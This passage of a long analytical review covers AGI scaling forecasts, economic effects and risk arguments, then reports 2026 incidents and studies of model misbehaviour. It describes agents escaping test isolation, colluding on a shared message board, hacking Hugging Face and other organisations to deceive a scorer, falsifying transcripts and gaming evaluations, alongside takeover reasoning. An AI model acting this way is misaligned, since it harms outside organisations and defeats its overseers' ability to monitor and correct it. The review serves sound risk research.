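Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that the scaling of pretraining is already slowing, and that the scaling of RL and longer thinking soon will too. In February 2026 he thought RL could grow about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He doesn't rule out a new kind of scaling, but nobody can count on one arriving in time, so he expects compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half.

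If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute supplies about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, so halving its contribution would slow the total by only about 30%. Ord also expected a little slowing in 2026, but the measured trends sped up. That counts slightly against him, though his main forecast is for 2027 and later.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data and energy will probably continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Epoch's essay on lead times is closer to Ord's view. The two Epoch pieces differ mainly on whether investors will pay for what is physically possible.

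Algorithmic progress softens any slowdown because it reduces the compute needed for a given ability. *From AGI to ASI* cites estimates that this requirement falls three- to sixfold a year, while Patel and Han's small models imply about twofold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* points out that if algorithms improved threefold and hardware 1.4-fold each year, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if budgets stopped growing. The table shows how many months a tenfold increase takes under different assumptions.

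| Growth in physical compute | Algorithms 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 2.5-fold | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| 1.4-fold | 27 | 19 | 13 |

The figures in the lower rows are probably too optimistic. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. AI that does more of the research could speed it up.

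Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters as much as uncertainty about power or money. Suppose AGI would take 10^31 operations with the methods of 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take 4 × 10^28 operations after five years, well within Epoch's projection for 2030, but if they only doubled in efficiency each year, it would take 3 × 10^29, slightly beyond the projection.

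### How to tell which limit binds

The price of renting a chip would help to show whether compute is limited by supply or by money. It should rise if companies want more compute than suppliers can provide, and fall if investors lose confidence while chips and electricity remain available. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which suggests that supply was the tighter limit at that time.

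If electricity is the obstacle, finished chips will sit in warehouses or in buildings without a power connection. If chips or memory are the obstacle, sites with power will stand half empty. A shortage of text would leave a large training run with a higher loss than the scaling law predicts, while an equally large run with fresh data would match the prediction.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before 1 June 2027. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use about 10^28 operations by then, so growth would have slowed sharply if nobody had reached 10^27. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether such a run has happened.

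## Models and arguments about what would follow

The consequences of AGI would depend partly on how developers built it. An AGI that came from a new idea and ran on modest equipment could appear almost anywhere, and its inventors might struggle to get enough chips to use it widely. If scaling produced AGI through a record training run, the company that built it would already have an enormous cluster and could run the model on it as soon as training ended. The company would also have limited control over the model's goals, because training adjusts billions of parameters to get good scores and nobody specifies the goals directly.

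### How many copies one cluster could run

Suppose a cluster performs 5 × 10^26 operations of training, about as many as for Grok 4, in 100 days. That is 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. To write a token, a model performs about two operations for each active parameter (the ones it uses for that token). With 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, so the same cluster could write

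(5.8 × 10^19) / (2 × 10^11) ≈ 290 million tokens a second

At ten tokens a second each, that is enough for about 29 million copies of the model.

The true number would probably be lower. The calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train one. Training often reaches about 40% of a chip's top speed, while Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5% to 30% for running models, partly because chips spend time waiting for memory when texts are long. At 10%, the cluster could run about 7 million copies. An AGI might have more active parameters, and five times as many would cut the number by another factor of five. The company would also need some of the chips for experiments and for training the next model.

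The number of copies also differs from the number of workers they could replace, which depends on how many tokens the model needs for a day's work. At full training efficiency, the cluster would generate about 25 trillion tokens a day. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for human thinking speed and for GPT-5's token use on software tasks.

| Tokens for one working day | Basis | Workers at training efficiency | Workers at a quarter of it |
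|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 104 million | 26 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5, low estimate | 31 million | 8 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5, high estimate | 3 million | 0.8 million |

Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks GPT-5 could do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The interval is so wide that the estimate is only a rough guide to scale, but even the low end is 40 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies.

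The first AGI might be much scarcer than this if it has to think for a very long time to match an expert. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* describes a hypothetical developer with $15 million worth of compute an hour, and an AI that costs ten times as much as a $300-an-hour expert for the same work. The developer could run 5,000 of these AIs, and since each can work about four times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of 20,000 experts. The essay forecasts rapid efficiency gains. If efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, the 20,000 would become a million after one year. If costs fell only fourfold a year, the conservative rate that Genewein and colleagues use, reaching a million would take nearly three years.

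If the company assigned the copies to AI research, they could far outnumber the human researchers. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are behind current progress, and predicts that a similar number of human-level AI workers would speed it up substantially. But the copies would have to share the chips they need for experiments, so progress need not grow in proportion to their number. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme about five times faster. Research speed would then be roughly proportional to compute to the power of 0.7. If the exponent for the number of researchers were the remaining 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would make research about eight times as fast. This calculation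 rests on one person's guess.

Copies of an AI have an advantage over a human workforce of the same size. Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an AI's memory along with its program, so the other copies can immediately have whatever one has learned. But copies also share their faults. If one has a harmful aim or falls for a trick, the rest probably do too, and using a second copy to check the first gives less protection than a second person would.

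### Who would have it first

Only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs, so if scaling produces AGI, one of them would probably build it first. That company could use the model internally for months before releasing it, and outsiders might not know it existed.

Other developers would probably catch up fairly soon. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lag is a factor of only 1.8 in effective compute. The lag could be larger on abilities that benchmarks measure badly, and developers might stop publishing models they considered dangerous.

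A short lag may also matter more once AI speeds up research. If effective compute grew four times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same three months would mean a tenfold difference in effective compute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the general point that a lead of the same length gives a bigger advantage when capabilities rise faster.

If the first company published its model's parameters, others could use the same model, but groups with fewer chips could run fewer copies. On the assumptions above, an H100 running at 10% of its top speed could support about 100 copies, so a group with 1,000 H100s could run about 100,000, compared with 7 million on the training cluster. Open models would therefore reduce the first company's advantage without removing it. They would also let criminals strip out the safeguards, and nobody could recall the parameters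 once they were published.

### Output and wages

The simplest argument for explosive growth is that a shortage of workers limits the economy, and companies can double the number of AI chips in a year but nobody can double the number of people. Economists often assume that output is proportional to

K^0.35 × L^0.65

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. Suppose AI can do every job and the number of digital workers starts at 7 million and grows tenfold each year, while the human workforce stays at 3.5 billion and capital doesn't change.

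| Years | Digital workers | Change in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | +0.1% | −0.1% |
| 1 | 70 million | +1.3% | −0.7% |
| 2 | 700 million | +13% | −6% |
| 3 | 7 billion | +104% | −32% |

For the first year, the effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom, but by the third year output would have doubled. Wages would fall because more workers would share the same machines. If capital also tripled by then, output would triple and wages would return to their starting level.

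That recovery is possible only if people remain worth hiring. An employer won't pay a person much more than an AI would cost for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do a debugging task for $1 to $10, while an engineer would take an hour and cost $50 to $100. If AI could do every job at such prices, the economy as a whole would be richer, but most people could not live on their wages and would need income from capital or from the state.

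Bottlenecks change these results greatly. AGI, as defined here, does cognitive work, so people will still have to lay pipes and nurse patients until robots can. Suppose every product needs fixed amounts of work that AI can do and work that it can't. If AI takes over half of all work and people move to the other half, output can at most double. At 90% it can rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Labor for the remaining work becomes scarce, so wages for it may rise sharply. High wages also give companies a strong reason to automate that work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) find that wages can rise for a while in this way and then collapse as the last tasks are automated.

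Economists' forecasts differ in large part because they assume that AI will take over different shares of work. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of tasks for which he assumed companies would find AI profitable, about 4.6%, by the assumed cost saving on each, about 14.4%. His forecast is for limited AI, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, just as the explosive forecasts are of little use for predicting the effects of an AI that can do most jobs but not all of them.

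### What people could gain

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, getting the treatments a year sooner would save about 6 million lives. AGI could also give people who can't afford a doctor, a lawyer or a tutor help that is at least as good. These benefits are large, and anyone who argues for delay has to weigh the harm of postponing them.

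Some of the benefits don't depend on AGI. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fell fourfold each year, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. Work that only the richest companies can now pay for, such as having groups of AI agents propose and criticise new uses for existing drugs, would become widely available even if models stopped improving. They also warn that even an AI far beyond human ability might not cure ageing or restore the climate. Clinical trials, for example, take years partly because doctors have to wait to see how patients fare.

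Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio accepts that the benefits of AGI could be immense. But in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he thinks doubling life expectancy isn't worth a risk of everyone dying, and would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later". This is persuasive if a delay would make AGI much safer, but much less so otherwise.

### Misaligned aims and the usefulness of power

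The best-known argument for severe harm begins with misalignment. Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so they reward behaviour that looks good to them. Bengio compares the problem to writing laws for companies. A model with a goal and an imperfect list of prohibitions may look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do, and a model smarter than any legal team would find more.

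The second part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful whether an agent wants to cure malaria or win at chess. An AI could therefore resist being switched off without hating people or valuing its survival for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively work against the people cleaning it up.

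Even if power would be useful to an AI, the AI may not try to take over. Suppose it values complete control at 1, a failed takeover at 0 and continued cooperation at c. If a takeover would succeed with probability p, the AI gains by trying only when p is greater than c. An AI that gets most of what it wants by cooperating (c = 0.9) would need a more than 90% chance of success, while one that gets little (c = 0.1) would need only a more than 10% chance. The instrumental convergence argument is therefore much stronger for AIs with vast ambitions and a good chance of winning than for AIs with modest or short-term goals.

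The same calculation implies that if an AI is waiting for better odds, its good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Carlsmith notes that such an AI might cooperate long after its release and turn on people only once they had been weakened, for example by other disasters.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith put numbers on the argument. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how having power over people would affect those plans. The table gives his 2021 probability that each step would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones do. The last column comes from a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, whose answers Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

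| Step | Carlsmith | All steps so far | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
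| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, and it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps.

Whether scaling works mainly affects the first step. If scaling were certain to produce such systems by 2070, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the chance of building them at all were 20%, the total would fall to 1.6%. So someone who becomes convinced that scaling works should worry more, but not hugely more, unless that also changes their view of the later steps. It might, because fast scaling would leave less time to learn from small failures, and training systems by scoring their attempts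 gives developers little direct control over the systems' aims.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to over 10%. Even certainty about the first step would not have raised it that far, so he must have become more worried about later steps or about dangers outside the six steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future.

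Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce an estimate that is too low. A cautious person who never goes above 90% gets at most 53% after six steps, even if the conclusion is almost certain. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. The superforecasters' figures for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked about all six together. Carlsmith's total also leaves out catastrophes that don't follow his steps, such as one caused by an AI that lacks some of the abilities he listed.

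The superforecasters gave higher odds than Carlsmith did that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, but they were less worried overall because they expected people to notice and contain the failures. Carlsmith also sees the best reasons for hope in people's ability to do this. A power-seeking AI needs chips, money and human help, and it has to escape notice while it gets them. A frightening accident could lead to recalls, laws and treaties, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But he doubts that this will be enough if safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones, because cautious developers would then fall behind.

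Superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to discount their figures. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. But that error was about what AI could do, while their disagreement with Carlsmith is mostly about how people would respond.

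### Harm without a rebellion

AI that does exactly what its user wants can also do great harm. A terrorist group could run thousands of copies of an open model, each as capable as a human expert and able to work without rest. The damage would depend on whether defenders have more copies and whether attack is easier than defence. Finding software flaws helps both sides, because defenders can fix what they find, but there may be no equally quick fix for a new biological virus.

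A company or government with the first AGI could abuse it on a larger scale. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or leave. Someone with several million obedient AI workers would need far fewer people's consent. Bengio therefore treats control of AI and control of the people who own it as separate problems. Solving the first could make the second worse, since an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator.

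*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route in which nobody seizes power. States and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and most tax revenue comes from companies that own chips, governments have less reason to care what voters want. People may end up with very little influence even though each decision to replace a person with a cheaper machine can be sensible on its own.

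This argument depends less than Carlsmith's on AIs' goals and more on economics. It is strongest if wages collapse and weak if human work remains a bottleneck. People could also use the votes they have now to secure a share of the new wealth before they lose their bargaining power. Oil states offer a partial precedent. Many governments funded by oil instead of taxes are undemocratic, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy.

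### Whether training would produce dangerous aims

One argument for expecting misalignment is based on counting possible goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal could do well in training by pretending to share its developers' goals, while only a few goals would make it sincerely well behaved. According to this argument, training will therefore probably produce an AI that is only pretending.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn at all. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then sees 100 new pictures. There are 2^100 ways to label them, all compatible with perfect scores in training, and only one is entirely right. If you went by counting, you would expect about 50 correct labels, but a good network gets nearly all of them right. Training strongly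 favours some solutions over others, so you can infer very little from the number of possible solutions.

I think this defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours the aims developers intend.

 

If people reward answers that look right to them, a network could learn either to be right or to look right, because both fit the training equally well. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the third step also reflects other problems, such as how little developers understand about what goes on inside a model. He thought successful pretence was a fairly specific behaviour that might turn out to be rare.

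A more hopeful argument is that models pick up human-like aims because they learn from human writing. A model trained on millions of arguments about fairness and cruelty doesn't need developers to define these words. Later training only has to bring out a decent character that the model can already portray. If this is right, an AI is much less likely to kill everyone through a basic misunderstanding of its instructions.

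But a model can understand what people value without caring about it, and human writing is also full of tyrants and swindlers. Carlsmith remarks that the history of atrocities by intelligent humans isn't comforting. A person of average decency might behave badly if they had millions of copies and no one could stop them. The argument also gets weaker as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks whether or not a human would have used the same methods. Experiments on how models behave under pressure are better evidence than either argument.

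### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that even very capable AI would transform the world quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Hospitals, courts and banks adopt new tools slowly, for good reasons such as safety and liability, and have to reorganise their work to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They also expect people to keep control of AI by the means they use for other risky technologies, including audits, limited permissions and computer security, so an AI's intelligence won't automatically give it power.

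This is a good objection to the growth table above, in which digital workers start work as soon as the chips are ready. It is also a reason to assign lower probabilities to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps, since each organisation that adopts AI slowly has time to notice problems. But criminals don't wait for regulators, and a company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Such a company may also be in too much of a hurry to limit the AI's permissions.

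Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics and broadly shares their doubts. But he says their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change and don't show that the believers are wrong about its direction. He finds none of the arguments he knows decisive, so he thinks sceptics should still take the possibility of a fast transformation seriously when they make collective decisions. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if the sceptics are right about speed. People would have decades to prevent it, but there might be no single event alarming enough to make them act.

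## Experiments, trials and incidents that bear on harm

Researchers have started to measure how often trained models misbehave and how much they help people who want to do harm. Arguments about goals and incentives can't establish either. Researchers have given models bad habits on purpose, tried to train such habits away, and compared AI with people, or people with and without AI, on tasks that matter for misuse. Since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to study real incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models older than GPT-6 Astra.

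### Bad habits that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity as it read a question before the harmful training to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to find the vulnerable topics in advance.

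This set-up is artificial, since no ordinary developer would choose to train a model on examples of misbehaviour. But developers can reward misbehaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model earns a good score in a way nobody intended, such as by tampering with the tests that check its program. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat like this went on to misbehave in other ways. The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a similar experiment by Taylor and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, and then began to produce fantasies about setting up dictatorships.

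The post also describes a hopeful result from Anthropic's study, in which an instruction telling the model how to regard the cheating can stop the cheating from spreading. If the training had simply damaged the network, a sentence in the prompt should not help much. The post suggests that the model infers from its training what kind of role it is playing. If so, developers may have a simple remedy, but they need to know which training tasks the model is likely to cheat on.

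### Training bad habits away

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results.

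For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the fractions closed, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero.

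The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the ten, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and the best automated method beat the best human idea every time. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150.

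Most of the target models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, though the approach also worked on two models with 32 and 72 billion. A more serious limitation is that all ten problems already had good benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research tasks where neither people nor AI can reliably spot mistakes. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain a critical error, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model.

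Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents doing the repairs, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and some hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. The researchers excluded these runs, but they can't know how many others they missed.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use leading language models as well as the internet, and half to use only the internet. The models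 ran without their safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate (95% confidence interval). A similar trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

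The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the interval around that estimate includes no effect. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

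AI helped more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work evidently requires manual skill and a lot of practice as well as knowledge.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn novices into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about later models, which may make fewer mistakes, or about groups with more training and time. An AGI that could watch a novice through a camera and correct each movement might help with the skills these models could not teach.

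### Persuasion by text

Persuasion needs no laboratory skills, and AI already persuades people better than human experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much human persuaders changed these ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

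| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

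The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A rule that slowed chatbots might reduce the danger, although people who run their own models could ignore it.

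The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. In ordinary life they could ignore a stranger's message, and they might trust a person more face to face. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, as the charity experiment shows. But fraudsters and political campaigns could use the same ability very cheaply, and a misaligned AI could use it on the people who check its behaviour.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

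On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in. Five days later OpenAI announced that its AI agents were involved.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw to obtain a secret piece of text, called the flag. The agents were supposed to work without access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

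Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared server and to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report that about 1,200 agents then exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

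The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the intended flaw. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks with the flags they had, without the attack.

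The agents did real but limited damage. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

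Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. For these agents, the transcripts contradict Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover harming an outside company. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused, but of the 533 active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined.

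### Causes and missed warnings

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces part of the behaviour to training. It describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program but instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate on some tasks, and it believes they extended the habit to tasks they were meant to do alone.

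The impossible tasks made matters worse. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

Better safeguards might have prevented the attack. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products made such break-ins rarer, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the intrusion, but nobody had switched it on for the tests in which the attack happened.

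OpenAI staff also missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. Even after an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not realize that the agents were communicating.

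OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It paused some training, which delayed its research.

The outside investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future investigations to answer both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken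 part in the attack, to analyse most of the records. They could not rule out that the model misled them.

### Anthropic's three cases

The OpenAI case led Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. It found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the search began and notified the organisations four days later.

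These cases are weaker evidence of bad aims than the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario and told them to find a flag on another machine, but the tests had access to the real internet. A model could therefore have attacked a real company because it thought the company was part of the exercise. The victim suffers the same harm either way. Better isolation prevents this kind of mistake, but an agent that knows it has left the exercise and carries on also needs better training.

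The summer's cases were not the last. In late November Mowshowitz was still reporting new hacking incidents.

### When models know they are being tested

OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model, aiming to score well, reasons explicitly about how its developers train or test it. In the Hugging Face case, this reasoning made the agents behave worse. It could also make a model look safer than it is, if the model recognises a safety test and behaves well only for the test.

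Suppose one model in five would be dangerous when it thought nobody was checking, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models while passing all the safe ones. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, that chance rises to 12%. If nine in ten do so, it rises to 18.5%, close to the 20% chance before the test.

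This weakens reassuring results most for the strongest models, because they are probably the best at recognising tests. It matters less for the small models that Chen's agents trained. A failed test is still informative, though it can exaggerate the danger if the model treats the test as a game.

Models can also tamper with test records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The trials were small, and the entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents described their plans openly in their private reasoning, which is why the investigators could learn so much. Future models might learn to hide their reasoning, especially if developers penalize them for what it reveals.

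### Whether misbehaviour grows with capability

Cheating, attempts to probe computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common as OpenAI trained its research model. But the training that made the model more capable also rewarded it for cheating, so OpenAI's data can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that reward. The large improvement with OpenAI's public software suggests that instructions matter a great deal. Chen's experiment also shows that developers can reduce misbehaviour they know how to measure. None of these studies compares increasingly capable models on the same tasks under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether capability itself makes models behave better or worse.

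Harm could grow even if the rate of misbehaviour fell. If developers cut serious misbehaviour from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while the number of tasks grew a hundredfold, there would be ten times as many incidents, and more capable systems would be causing them. One agent can also lead others to misbehave. A single agent started the main message board in July, so even a very low rate of misbehaviour could be dangerous among thousands of agents that can communicate.

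### Why the lack of a catastrophe proves little

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but we can infer little about AGI from this. Even if the risk were the same every year, the four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release would rule out only an annual risk above 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The risk is also unlikely to stay the same, because the systems keep changing. People who think AGI would be disastrous and people who think it would be safe could both have expected GPT-4 to be harmless, so its harmlessness is evidence only against those who predicted a catastrophe from models of that strength. Current systems may also do little harm because they aren't capable of more. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, the agents still running could do little about it. An AGI might have prepared for that, or might behave well until it was confident of succeeding.

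For the same reason, the incidents of 2026 can't show that AGI would be catastrophic. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they had any plan beyond it. The incidents are better evidence of whether people notice and contain failures. The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith mainly because they expected people to do so. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about three days of the first break-in. OpenAI, which had all the records, took about eight weeks after it first saw the message board to begin containing its agents, and an AGI could do far more damage in that time.

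## Whether regulation would be regretted: decision models and past cases

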